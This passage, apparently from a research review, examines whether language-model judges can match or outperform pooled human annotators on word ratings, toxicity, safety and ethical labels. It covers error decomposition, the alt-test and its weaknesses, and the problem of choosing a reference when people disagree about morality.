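| Science questions | 29.5% | 60.0% | 45.0% |
| Chinese vocabulary | 37.4% | 58.3% | 95.8% |

The last row shows one of the four tasks on which the model kept its lead. Most of the workers presumably did not know the Chinese words, and pooling answers doesn't help when nobody in the pool knows the word.

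These crowds were much larger than most projects can afford, with ten labels per item on the sentence task and between 36 and 110 on the quizzes. When Li drew five labels per item at random, a majority vote reached 84.6% on the sentence task and 29.0% on the analogies, and the model was ahead again on both. The quizzes are also short, and the large crowd's lead on the analogies is five questions out of 30.

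### Predicting what a group finds toxic

*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to ethical labels, though it concerns toxicity. For each of 120 online comments, about 55 women, 55 men and 15 non-binary people judged whether the comment was toxic, and the share of each group who said it was served as the reference. Other people and a range of language models tried to predict that share without seeing the judgements.

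For women's judgements, one estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's verdicts. Individual women can be inaccurate about their own group because a single yes-or-no verdict is a very rough estimate of a share. If 70% of women find a comment toxic, each verdict counts as either 1 or 0, and its mean squared error is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. Averaging k verdicts reduces this to 0.21/k. A model can therefore match three to five women and still make quite large errors. In this example, a model that always answered 50% would be 20 points out, but its squared error of 0.04 would be about the same as that of five women's averaged verdicts.

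Amin and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting the error into parts. If we average k estimates for the same item, the mean squared error is

bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k.

The bias is the average error that estimators of this kind make on the item. V is the variance of a single estimate's error around that average, and γ is the correlation between the remaining errors of any two estimators. Only the last term shrinks as k grows. The middle term remains because people who share a culture also share some of their errors.

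In this example with invented numbers, people underestimate a share by 10 points on average, with a variance of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.1. A model overestimates it by 15 points, with a variance of 0.001 and no correlation between repeated runs.

| Estimates averaged | Squared error, people | Squared error, model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.070 | 0.024 |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 0.021 | 0.023 |
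| No limit | 0.016 | 0.023 |

The model easily beats a single annotator despite its larger bias, because one person's estimate varies so much. Averaging ten runs of the model barely helps, since its estimates hardly vary. Averaging more annotators keeps reducing their error, and a large enough pool eventually beats the model.

The real results were partly similar. As Amin and colleagues averaged more people's predictions, the average improved quickly and then levelled off. Averaging repeated runs of one model helped little, and averaging models from different families helped slightly more. However, the averaged human predictions did not overtake the model within the study's limit of ten estimates, because people were biased too and systematically underestimated how many members of the group would object to a comment.

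It would be a mistake to treat a model's consistency as a sign of accuracy. Amin and colleagues compared models before and after post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave safely. In one version of Google's Gemma 3, post-training cut the variance from about 0.033 to 0.001 but raised the average bias from about 1 percentage point to 10. The model became much steadier and, on average, further from the group's view. (This bias is an average over all comments in which overestimates and underestimates cancel, so errors on single comments can be larger.)

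Judges in safety evaluations usually return a verdict instead of a share, so it takes fewer pooled annotators to match them on contested items. Suppose the judge and a majority share p of the group call a comment toxic. As an estimate of that share, the verdict has a squared error of (1 − p)², compared with an expected p(1 − p) for one person's label, so matching it takes p/(1 − p) people. That is nine people when 90% agree but only one and a half when 60% agree. If the judge gives the minority's label, its verdict is a less accurate estimate than one person's label.

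### Reasoning and smaller groups

Amin and colleagues found that reasoning first often made models worse at predicting a group's view. In the reasoning they inspected, models tended to switch from estimating how people would react to deciding whether the comment met a definition of toxicity, which the researchers call "criterion drift". For example, when given a comment that insulted all men, a reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3 noted that non-binary people were not the target and predicted that 42% of them would find it toxic, but 89% did.

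In the cases examined, reasoning lowered the models' toxicity estimates. This improved the estimates of a smaller Qwen3 model, which had been too high, and worsened those of models that were already too low.

Drift of this kind is a source of error when an evaluator wants to know how users would react, but not when the evaluator wants to know whether a response breaks a written rule, because the judge should then be applying a definition. The results on reasoning therefore provide little evidence about a judge such as the one in *EUDAIMONIA*, which checks responses against stated requirements.

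The models' advantage also weakened for some smaller groups. Amin and colleagues used DICES, a set of chatbot conversations that more than 100 people each rated for safety. All 16 models in this comparison predicted the views of college-educated Black and Latino women less accurately than those of college-educated people in general. But for several models, error fell when the target narrowed from young adults to young men with no more than a high school education.

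A model can also predict each group's average view fairly well while missing the differences between groups. Amin and colleagues tested this by asking which comments non-binary people and men judged differently. Predictions by people from those groups correlated at 0.31 with the real differences. The correlation was below 0.08 for three of the reasoning models, although GPT-5.1 did about as well as people when it reasoned less. The best models were statistically indistinguishable from people at predicting differences between women and men.

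### Pooling people with the model

An evaluator can combine a model with human annotators. If the model matches K pooled annotators, adding it to a group of k people gives a pool equivalent to k + K people, provided that errors are independent and the model gets the weight of K people.

Trott tried two simpler weightings. In one, GPT-4's rating counted for half of the final average, however many people were in the group, and in the other, GPT-4 counted as one more participant. On concreteness, both beat GPT-4 alone and groups of fewer than six people without GPT-4. Giving GPT-4 half the weight worked better where it took many people to match GPT-4, as on valence, but it became a handicap as the human group grew. Counting GPT-4 as one participant was safer in large groups but made less use of its accuracy in small ones.

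He et al. added GPT-4 to their crowd as another worker. With one-coin Dawid–Skene, accuracy rose to 87.5%, compared with 83.6% for GPT-4 alone and 81.5% for the crowd alone. The gain came mainly from segments that reported findings, the one category in which the pooled crowd was slightly better than GPT-4.

However, only two of the 16 combinations of interface and algorithm that He and colleagues examined beat GPT-4 alone. Majority voting on the same interface gave a combined accuracy of 58.3%, because many inaccurate workers outvoted GPT-4. Pooling also lowered accuracy in Li's Chinese vocabulary quiz, where GPT-3.5 scored 95.8% alone and 79.2% after Li pooled three of its runs with the crowd.

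Combining people with a judge should therefore help most when they notice different things and the evaluator has some trusted labels for setting the weights. Reviewers who are lenient about the same conduct as the judge would add little, however many there were.

### What carries over to ethical labels

The reference for word ratings and toxicity shares is the average opinion of a group, so a large enough random sample of the group must eventually be right. Many ethical labels lack this kind of reference. If a label is meant to record whether an action broke a rule or deceived someone, a large crowd can still be wrong. He and colleagues' task is closer to this kind of label, because workers applied written definitions and an expert supplied the reference, but sorting sentences from abstracts raises few moral disagreements. Amin and colleagues caution that their results may not transfer to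 moral judgements.

The error formula also applies to ethical labels, since it makes no assumption about the subject matter. A consistent model will tend to beat individuals on any task where individuals vary a lot, and running it again will not correct its bias. The number of people needed to match the model does not carry over, because it ranged from 2 to 11 across Trott's four sets of word ratings, even with the same model and much the same procedure.

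For safety labels, the best available substitute is to calculate the number from agreement figures, as the previous section did for *PreAct-Bench*. In the study of reasoning models by Li and colleagues, severity scores for the models' reasoning correlated at 0.742 between two people and 0.799 between a judge and a person. For final answers, the correlations were 0.780 and 0.820. If errors are independent, a judge matched the pooled scores of about 2.1 people on reasoning and 1.8 on final answers. These are rough estimates, and shared errors would lower them. Even without that reduction, three pooled annotators would probably have done better than the judge.

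Other work suggests some reason to doubt the independence assumption here. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models and crowd workers with human coders on tasks from 14 papers. The models agreed with the coders more closely than the crowd workers did, with an average alpha of 0.329 against 0.199. But crowd workers, coders and models tended to find the same texts ambiguous. If those texts also lead people to the same wrong label, adding more people will help less than the formula predicts.

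Most ethical datasets have too few annotators per item to show how many people it takes to match a model. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), which compares people's and models' ethical judgements, used three annotators per item and treated the majority label as a practical point of comparison, not as moral truth. The method of Resnick and colleagues has to hold one annotator back, so with three it can test panels of at most two. It could show that a model is worth more than two people, but not how many more. DICES has enough ratings to trace the whole curve for conversational safety, but Amin and colleagues used it to study how model error varies between groups and did not compare models with panels of its raters.

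## What does passing a formal replacement test establish?

The comparisons so far give no rule for deciding when a model's labels are good enough to use. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test, the alt-test, that gives a yes-or-no answer. It requires at least three annotators who label the same 50 to 100 items, but no reference labels.

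Researchers now use the replacement test to justify their model judges. For example, *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) ran it with three graduate students on two sets of items, one of 74 and one of 72. The paper describes a passing model as one that "outperforms over half of the human annotators". A pass shows less than that because of how the test defines a win.

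### One annotator at a time

The test leaves out each annotator in turn and compares the model with that person on how well each agrees with the remaining annotators.

Suppose Ana calls an action acceptable, while Ben, Chloe and the model all call it a violation. With Ana left out, the model agrees with both remaining annotators and scores 1, while Ana agrees with neither and scores 0. With Ben left out, he and the model both agree with Chloe but not with Ana, so they tie at 0.5.

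Suppose that over 100 actions, Ana scores higher than the model on 16, the model scores higher than Ana on 12, and they tie on 72. The model's "advantage probability" is the share of actions on which it scores at least as high as Ana, including ties, which is 0.84. Ana's, calculated the same way, is 0.88.

Ana matches the other annotators slightly better than the model does, but the model can still win because the test subtracts an allowance, ε, from Ana's probability to account for the higher cost of human labels. The model wins if 0.84 is significantly higher than 0.88 − ε. Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled (trained students, for example) and 0.1 when they are crowd workers.

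To check significance, score each item +1 if Ana does better, −1 if the model does and 0 for a tie. The mean score is 0.04 and the standard deviation is about 0.53, so with ε at 0.2 the test statistic is

t = (0.04 − 0.2) / (0.53 / √100) ≈ −3.0.

If Ana's true lead were 0.2 or more, a result this favourable to the model would occur about 0.2% of the time (a p-value of 0.002), so the model wins. With ε at 0.15 the p-value is 0.02, and with ε at 0.1 it is 0.13, which is too high for a win.

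The researcher then repeats the comparison for Ben and Chloe. More comparisons make a false win more likely, so the test applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which keeps the expected share of false wins among all wins to at most 5%. With three annotators, the limits are about 0.009 for the smallest p-value, 0.018 for the next and 0.027 for the largest. The largest p-value that falls within its limit counts as a win, as do all smaller ones. At an ε of 0.15, Ana's p-value of 0.02 would count only if the other two were also below 0.027.

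The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators, which means two out of three here.

### Results with 2024 models

Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, on ten datasets. The scores are out of date, but they show how the test works in practice. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed, although on one of these, ratings of summaries, models passed only after seeing four labelled examples. No model passed on the tenth, MT-Bench, in which experts chose the better of two chatbot conversations.

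A model can pass the test while matching the majority label on fewer than half of the items. In one dataset, crowd workers sorted pairs of words into 16 types of relation, and any two workers agreed only 33% of the time. GPT-4o matched the majority label on 38% of items and passed by winning against four of the eight workers.

Results also varied a lot between aspects of the same task. In the LGBTeen dataset, annotators answered ten questions about replies to queer teenagers who had asked for support. With all ten questions combined, GPT-4o won against three of the four annotators, but when Calderon and colleagues tested each question separately, it passed on only three. One of the seven it failed was whether the advice was safe and took account of the writer's risks. Only GPT-4o-mini and Mistral 7B passed on that question, and no model passed on recognising the writer's mental state.

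Some of these failures may be due to sample size, because each separate test used 88 items instead of 880. GPT-4o's average advantage probability was higher on the safety question (0.87) than overall (0.77). A failure therefore doesn't show that a model is worse than the annotators. An evaluator who reports separate rates for deception, flattery and harm should still test the labels for each, because an overall pass doesn't show that the model can label every category well.

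Trying many models also makes a pass easier to find. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automatic grading, reports that at least one combination of model and prompt passed the alt-test on 90 of 103 grading criteria, but only 42% of the 5,787 combinations passed. The study tried an average of 56 combinations per criterion, and the correction described above covers the annotators but not the number of combinations. If each of 56 unsuitable combinations had an independent 2% chance of passing, at least one would pass 68% of the time.

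### How much worse can a passing model be?

Calderon and colleagues also simulated annotators and models, which let them set the true labels and the amount of error. When the model was exactly as error-prone as the annotators, it passed at an ε of 0.2 with fewer than 50 items. It did not pass when ε was below 0.1.

The test is meant to work this way. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers and others, classes it as a non-inferiority test. Medical researchers use such tests to show that a cheaper or gentler treatment is not worse than the standard one by more than a chosen margin.

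We can translate the margin into accuracy for a simple case. Suppose three annotators give yes-or-no labels and are each right with probability p, the model is right with probability q, and all errors are independent. An item affects the comparison with Ana only if she and the model disagree and the other two annotators agree with each other. Her expected lead works out as

(2p − 1)(p − q),

and with enough items, the model wins whenever this is less than ε.

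| Accuracy of each annotator | ε | Model accuracy needed to pass, with enough items |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1 | 84% |
| 95% | 0.2 | 73% |
| 80% | 0.1 | 63% |
| 80% | 0.2 | 47% |

In the last row, a model that tosses a coin would pass given enough items, though it would take thousands for this to become likely. With 200 items, a model that is right only 60% of the time would pass about half the time. Calderon and colleagues recommend a smaller ε than this when annotators agree poorly, as they would here, with a kappa of only 0.36.

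The average advantage probability, which Calderon and colleagues recommend for comparing models, can also look impressive because ties count in the model's favour. Against annotators who are right 80% of the time, a model that tossed a coin would score 0.74, and one that was right 85% of the time would score 0.92.

The choice of ε largely decided the results on the real datasets. Almost every model failed when ε was below 0.05 and passed when it was above 0.3. Calderon and colleagues accept any value the researcher can reasonably justify, and they list the consequences of labelling mistakes among the things to consider. In a safety evaluation, those consequences could justify an ε well below 0.2 even when the annotators are expensive experts.

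### A model that copies the majority

With no reference labels, the test rewards agreement with the group. Calderon and colleagues prove that for categorical labels, the best possible labeller always gives the majority label and has an advantage probability of exactly 1. For numerical ratings, the best labeller gives the average.

The proof for categories has two cases. If the left-out annotator gave the majority label, the majority labeller ties with them. Otherwise, at least as many annotators chose the majority label as chose theirs. Leaving the annotator out removes one vote from their label and none from the majority label, so the majority labeller scores higher.

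The result holds whether or not the majority is right. Suppose all three annotators approve the same 15 harmful actions out of 100 and label everything else correctly. A model that copies their labels has an advantage probability of 1. If a model instead labels all 100 actions correctly, it loses to every annotator on those 15, ties on the rest, and would fail the test even with ε at 0.2.

Omar and colleagues simulated a milder version in which people made half of their errors by choosing the same wrong label. Among models that were less noisy than the people, sharing this bias raised the pass rate on the alt-test from 90% to 98%.

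Sharing the annotators' bias did not help noisier models pass in this simulation. They passed only 1% of the time when they shared the bias, compared with 18% when only the annotators had it. The 18% probably overstates the problem. A noisy model's random labels were sometimes right, while the annotators' biased errors never were, so some of the "worse" models would have been at least as accurate as the annotators. Omar and colleagues still conclude that no test of this kind can detect errors that a model shares with its annotators.

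### When one label is very common

SummEval, a dataset of summary ratings, shows another way for a weak model to do well. Three experts rated 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. On consistency, which means getting the article's facts right, they gave 89% of summaries a 5, and Mistral 7B gave 97% a 5. Mistral's ratings had a correlation of only 0.10 with the experts', compared with 0.62 for GPT-4o. But Mistral had the highest advantage probability (0.87, compared with 0.44 for GPT-4o) and was the only model to pass the test on consistency without seeing labelled examples. It also ranked first on the four qualities combined.

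Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always answered 5 would pass on consistency. In most safety evaluations the common label is "acceptable", so the equivalent is a judge that never flags anything. Suppose that 10% of actions are violations, and that three annotators each catch 80% of the violations and wrongly flag 5% of the acceptable actions, with independent errors. The left-out annotator does better than the judge when they catch a violation that the other two also catch. The judge does better when the annotator wrongly flags an action that the other two don't. These cases nearly cancel out, leaving the annotator ahead by less than one action in 100. The judge would usually pass with 100 items, even at an ε of 0.1.

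To correct for this, Calderon and colleagues suggest weighting each item by the inverse of how common its majority label is among the remaining annotators. If violations and acceptable actions counted equally in the example, the annotator's lead would grow to about 22 points, and the judge would fail even at an ε of 0.2. But the weighting can't recover violations that most annotators missed. It also makes the sample less informative. With 10 violations among 100 items, the weighted sample provides only about as much information as 36 equally weighted items. An evaluator who expects few violations will therefore need many more than 100 items, or a sample that deliberately includes more violations.

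### Annotators who rarely agree

Weak annotators set a low standard in this test too, and Calderon and colleagues warn that researchers could deliberately choose weak annotators to help a model pass. They ask researchers to use experts where possible, describe the annotators and their training, publish the human labels, and always report how well the annotators agreed. If agreement is low, they recommend a smaller ε and more items.

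Omar and colleagues built a second test that automatically adjusts the allowance to how much people disagree. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. Allowing for sampling error, alpha may fall by no more than 10% of the human disagreement (one minus the alpha between people). If alpha between people is 0.20, for example, it can fall by at most 0.08. Unlike the alt-test, this test also works when different people label different items.

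The two tests agreed in 68 of 94 comparisons on real data. One of the largest differences was on the DICES chatbot safety ratings, where alpha between the human annotators was only 0.20. With each model's best prompt, the alt-test passed nine of 11 models at an ε of 0.1, and the new test passed four. One of the nine was Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, which won against 87% of the annotators. Replacing one human label with this model's label lowered alpha from 0.20 to 0.14. No reference labels exist for these conversations, so Omar and colleagues can't say which test was right.

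Their study also includes Scruples, a dataset of people's moral verdicts on real-life anecdotes. Alpha between people was 0.38. Replacing one of three labels with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised it to 0.45, while using Qwen3-14B's lowered it to 0.10. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore agreed with people's verdicts better than a typical person in the group did. That doesn't show that the verdicts were right, especially where people disagree for good reasons.

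Omar and colleagues checked the new test against known answers, although on a much easier task: labelling photographs, which people did correctly 94% of the time on average. They tried 45 combinations of model and prompt. Eight of the nine that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. People were right so often on this task that agreeing with them was nearly the same as being right.

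When annotators barely agree, a pass means very little. In simulations, a model that labelled at random began to pass the new test once alpha between annotators fell below 0.1, and below 0.05 it passed at least 62% of the time. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, and they stress that it evaluates whether a model can replace an annotator, not whether the labels contain a useful signal.

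### Replacing an annotator and outperforming one

Passing the alt-test supports the claim that, on the same kind of items, the model would fit the group of annotators about as well as most of its current members do, within the test's allowance. This can help an evaluator decide whether to use the model instead of hiring one more person from the same pool. The result is useful when people and models share the work and the annotators are known to be good.

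Evaluators often want to let the model label everything that people did not check, which was 95% of the outputs in *IndicSafe*. But a pass doesn't show that one model can replace a group of annotators, because a model can beat every annotator and still be less accurate than their majority vote.

Other replacement tests support different claims. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model is statistically indistinguishable from a human annotator. The researchers replace each person in turn with the model and check that agreement changes by no more than a set margin. Their model passed on film ratings but not on judging political claims. A model clearly better than people could fail this test by raising agreement too much.

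To test whether a model outperforms people, Calderon and colleagues recommend setting ε to zero and comparing everyone with trusted labels instead of with the other annotators. In their example, a model scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model beats the human average of 60, but its winning rate can be at most one third, so it fails.

This version needs more data. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time and three annotators are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. With ε at zero and no trusted labels, the test would need about 970 items to give the model an even chance of passing. With trusted labels it would need about 510, because the other annotators' mistakes would no longer affect the comparison. The usual sample of 50 to 100 items is far too small to show a five-point advantage in accuracy.

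## Whose judgement is the reference when people disagree about ethics?

The alt-test gives a model a better score when it agrees with most of the annotators. That makes sense if annotators disagree only because some make mistakes. On ethical questions, they may also disagree because the question is unclear or their moral views differ, which makes it harder to say which label the model should give.

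### Why annotators disagree

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, divide disagreement about safety labels into three kinds: failures to carry out the task, ambiguous policies and different values. It helps to split the second kind in two, making four in all, because either the rule or the case can be unclear. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call an incomplete definition "vagueness" and missing context "ambiguity".

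| Source | Example | What helps | Effect of a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | An annotator labels the user's request when the task is to label the reply | Training and quality checks | Usually outvotes the mistake |
| Unclear instructions | A rule bans offensive language but doesn't cover quoting it in a lesson | A clearer rule | Picks the most common reading |
| Ambiguous case | A transcript doesn't reveal whether an insult was a joke between friends | More context, or an "unclear" label | Picks the most common guess |
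| Moral difference | Annotators disagree about whether a kind lie is wrong | A decision about whose views count | Drops the minority view |

Only the first of these necessarily involves a mistake. Collecting more labels makes the majority more stable in all four cases, but it doesn't clarify the rule, supply the missing context or settle the moral question.

The sources of disagreement can be hard to tell apart. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a policy that asks for outputs encouraging freedom, equality and a sense of brotherhood. The wording is ambiguous, but anyone who clarifies it has to choose whose idea of equality to adopt. Asking annotators to explain their labels is expensive, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision.

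Oesterling and colleagues instead fit a simple model to each annotator's past labels, based on 483 concepts that a text may contain, such as references to ammunition. Comparing these models can reveal that two annotators treat the same concept differently. When the annotators were language models, the fitted models predicted their labels with more than 80% accuracy. Someone still has to work out whether a difference comes from how the annotators read the instructions or from what they value.

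Experts also disagree about ethics. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), clinical experts who rated the safety of mental health chatbots disagreed because they held different philosophies of care. Averaging their ratings could produce a score that fits none of those philosophies.

### What a majority label hides

Suppose that 60% of a population considers an action wrong and 40% considers it acceptable, after everyone has understood the case and thought about it carefully. Two separate panels of three people would reach the same majority label only 54% of the time, while two panels of 101 would do so about 96% of the time. Larger panels make the label much more reliable, but they don't reduce the disagreement in the population.

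Now take 100 such actions and a model that labels all of them wrong. With a large panel as the reference, the model is almost perfectly accurate, while a typical person matches the reference on only 60 of the 100. The model also agrees with individuals more often than they agree with each other (60% against 52%). In general, if a share p of people hold the majority view, a model that always gives the majority label has an advantage of

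(1 − p)(2p − 1)

over a second person. The advantage is largest, at 12.5 percentage points, when people split 75–25. A model can therefore win the comparison of agreement rates on questions where nobody has made a mistake.

The model's labels represent people's views poorly, because they suggest unanimous disapproval when 40% of people approve. This can change which tested model looks safer. Suppose one tested model takes 100 actions, each of which 45% of people object to, and another takes 30 actions that everyone objects to and 70 that nobody does. Majority labels give violation rates of 0% for the first model and 30% for the second, but the average share of people who object is 45% for the first and 30% for the second. An evaluator might have good reasons to give more weight to conduct that everyone condemns, but using majority labels builds in that choice without requiring anyone to defend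 it.

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how well models reproduce divided opinion. They used 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Each dilemma had an average of 32 judgements from readers. They rewrote the dilemmas to make them harder for models to recognise, then asked a model to judge each one as many times as readers had.

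The share of "acceptable" verdicts from GPT models differed from the human share by 25 percentage points on average, and a panel of models from several developers did slightly better, at 22. The models came close when people nearly all agreed. When people were almost evenly split, the gap grew to about 34 points for GPT models, and even the best models often repeated one verdict, usually "acceptable". Two random samples of 32 people from an evenly divided population would differ by only about 10 points.

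The average gap of 25 points is weaker evidence against the models than it may seem. Levels of consensus were spread fairly evenly between 50% and 100%, so a labeller that always gave the majority verdict would also be about 25 points off on average, even though it matched every majority label. The models are now old, and people who choose to comment on Reddit are not a random sample of any population, but neither fact affects this calculation.

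*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found a similar pattern in dilemmas about which patient should receive a donated kidney. Models tended to give a single recommendation where people disagreed, and in more than 75% of the responses where people expressed indecision, models did not. A single person also gives only one answer, but the paper argues that a model should be compared with a population when people query it repeatedly. A model that judges outputs in a safety evaluation is queried this way, and it may apply one contested view to every output.

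Pooling labels can also produce a rule that no annotator holds. Suppose one annotator flags only lies, a second flags only physical danger and a third flags only insults. A majority vote flags only conduct that involves at least two of these, so a lie that involves neither danger nor insult is not flagged.

Some weak evidence suggests that pooled labels are less coherent than individual ones. In *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*, Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024) gave models 45 labelled examples and tested how well they reproduced the labels on new texts. When the task was to identify moral values such as care and loyalty, every model reproduced the pooled labels less well than those of at least three of the five individual annotators. But these older models did poorly on the task in general, so their results may not be good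 evidence about the labels.

### Three things an ethical label could record

Suppose a chatbot helps a user write a message falsely telling her employer that she is ill, so that she can attend her daughter's school play. The developer's policy forbids helping users deceive others, but 60% of the public considers the help acceptable. The right label depends on what the evaluator wants it to record, such as compliance with the policy or public opinion.

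If the label records whether the chatbot followed the written policy, the correct label is "violation". An annotator who approves of the lie and labels the help acceptable has made an error, however many people share that view. Developers can publish the rules in advance, and reviewers can check labels against them. A model beats a person if it applies the rules correctly more often than the person does. The earlier results on independent errors and pooling fit best when the target is policy compliance. However, a correct label is only as good as the rule, and where the rule is vague, someone still has to make a moral choice.

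An evaluator could instead want to know how a population judges the conduct. The reference is then the share of people who find it acceptable, say 60%, and the model beats a person by estimating that share more closely. A person who answers "acceptable" is counted as estimating 100%, which is 40 points off, while a model that estimates 70% is 10 points off. Amin and colleagues' results on toxicity suggest that a model can easily win this comparison when each person gives only a yes-or-no verdict.

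The case for this target is that people have to live with AI systems and often disagree about them in good faith, so an evaluator needs a reason to ignore 40% of those people. The main objections are that someone has to choose the population, whose choice may determine the result, and that a survey records prejudice as faithfully as careful judgement.

The most ambitious target is whether the conduct is in fact wrong, regardless of policy or public opinion. Majorities have accepted serious wrongs, including slavery, and most of us would say they were mistaken, not just that opinion later changed. Someone who argues that a policy is bad is also appealing to a standard beyond the policy.

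This third meaning is the most natural reading of "labelling ethics better than people", but it is also the hardest to test. Philosophers disagree about whether moral facts exist, and those who think they do have no agreed set of reference labels. Agreement with people is evidence that a label is correct only to the extent that people tend to judge correctly.

The three targets mostly coincide on conduct that nearly everyone condemns and every sensible policy forbids, such as torturing someone for fun. They differ on contested cases, where annotators also disagree and a model can improve most on an individual annotator.

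### The same verdict for different reasons

Two labellers can give the same verdict for different reasons, and those reasons may lead them to different verdicts on a new case. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* therefore collected reasons as well as labels. It used 500 short items from ETHICS, an existing set of moral questions, with 100 on each of five subjects: everyday wrongdoing, duties and excuses, justice, welfare, and character. Three people annotated each item, drawn from a pool of five with broadly Central European backgrounds.

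Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority label on 88% to 89% of items, while pairs of annotators agreed with each other 88.1% of the time. The paper also reports a kappa of up to 0.857 between a model and the majority, compared with 0.755 between people, which seems to clearly favour the models.

However, the two kappas assume very different levels of chance agreement, about 22% for the first and 51% for the second, calculated from the percentages. If chance agreement were 51% for both, the best model's kappa would be about 0.77. The models are also compared with a majority label, while the figure for people compares individuals. These results don't establish that the models did better than a typical annotator.

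The reasons differed most on excuses. In one item, someone asks a driver whether he is supposed to pay cash at the toll booth, and he says no, because he stole the car. All three annotators and all seven models rejected this excuse. Two annotators marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, but every model marked it as morally wrong. Across all items of this kind, "irrelevant" was the annotators' most common choice (37.9%), while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. A labeller that reacts to the theft could mislabel a similar case, such as a driver who can't pay because a thief took his wallet.

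On everyday wrongdoing, people and models both cited harm most often. Disrespect made up 25.7% of the principles the leading models chose, compared with 18.4% for people, who cited broken promises and dishonesty more often than those models did.

People also differed a lot from each other. On everyday wrongdoing, the average overlap between the principles two people chose was 0.42, where 1 means identical choices and 0 means none in common. It was 0.35 between a person and a model, and 0.69 between two of the leading models. So models differed from people only slightly more than people differed from each other, but the models tended to differ in the same direction. The reasons a model gives may not be what produced its label, and *Agreement Is Not Alignment* treats them only as stated reasons.

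Whether a model's answer counts as wrong can depend on the reference, as one item from the justice set shows. A seller claims to deserve good publicity from a customer because he sold him a nice truck. All three annotators found this reasonable, but the leading models didn't. The models are wrong by the majority label, but three people are too few to represent a population, there is no written rule to consult, and it isn't obvious that the annotators are right.

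*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) provides more direct evidence about new cases, because it measured how judgements shifted when the details of moral scenarios changed. People's judgements shifted more when relationships or emotions changed than when consequences did. A model's agreement with people on the original scenarios was a poor predictor of whether its judgements would shift in the same way. One small model had an agreement rate of only 0.35 on those scenarios, but its shifts followed people's closely. Good agreement on a validation sample is therefore weak evidence of agreement on scenarios that differ from the sample in morally important ways.

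### Should human labels take precedence?

When a model and a person disagree, evaluators usually count the disagreement as the model's mistake. Kentaro Nakamura, Jing Ling Tan and George Yean argue against this default in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 political science studies and sampled 100 texts for each question. The questions include whether a passage discusses fiscal policy or uses moral rhetoric, but none is about whether conduct is wrong.

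The three researchers, all doctoral students in political science, and 13 models labelled the texts independently, using the same written instructions, or codebook. The researchers also recruited 165 crowd workers, who each labelled 20 texts from one study.

Every model except the oldest agreed with the three coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other, and both kinds of agreement were lower on the same tasks. On the seven tasks where the coders agreed best, average alpha was 0.61 between coders and 0.47 to 0.64 between these models and the coders. On the other seven tasks, it was 0.28 between coders and 0.29 to 0.44 between the same models and the coders.

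Coders and models struggled with the same texts. On the better tasks, the models matched the third coder 89% of the time on average when the other two coders agreed about a text, and 66% of the time when those two disagreed. When two coders disagree, the third coder's label decides the majority, so the models matched the majority label on only about two thirds of the texts that split the coders.

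Nakamura, Tan and Yean then rewrote the codebook for one of the hardest tasks, adding clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Alpha between the coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. The coders had seen the texts before and had helped write the new rules, which may explain part of the gain. But most of the recent models improved too, so unclear instructions were probably a large part of the problem. Two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions.

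Replacing individual coders' labels with their majority label raised the models' average alpha by 0.08, and pooling the models by majority vote instead raised it by 0.07. The researchers caution that higher agreement need not mean greater accuracy, because a majority may override an equally defensible minority reading.

They argue that when a model and a person disagree, the model may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or both labels may be defensible. Comparing the model's label with the human's can't show which of these is true. If models agree with attentive people as much as those people agree with each other, and struggle with the same texts, there is little reason to assume that the human label is better.

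This is a good argument against giving human labels automatic precedence, but a weaker one for the claim that the disputed texts have no right answer. Texts that are hard for both people and models would produce much the same pattern. Suppose every text has a correct label, and that people and models are both right 95% of the time on easy texts and 60% of the time on hard ones. Any two labellers would then disagree on 9.5% of easy texts and 48% of hard ones. If a text were so misleading that almost everyone chose the same wrong label, disagreement would fall again and the text would look easy, so the most serious shared errors may be among the texts on which almost everyone agrees.

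A small comparison with specialists bears on both possibilities. Five specialists labelled texts from two of the tasks. Half the texts were contested, meaning the models agreed on them least, and half were uncontested, meaning the models agreed on them most. On the contested texts, specialists agreed with each other only 60% of the time, so expertise did not resolve the disagreement. On the uncontested texts, the models agreed with each other 98.6% of the time and with the three coders 95.9% of the time, but with the specialists only 89.5% of the time. This gap would appear if coders and models shared a few errors that specialists avoid. But there were only 20 uncontested texts, so one or two of them could account for it, and the specialists did not fully agree with each other either.

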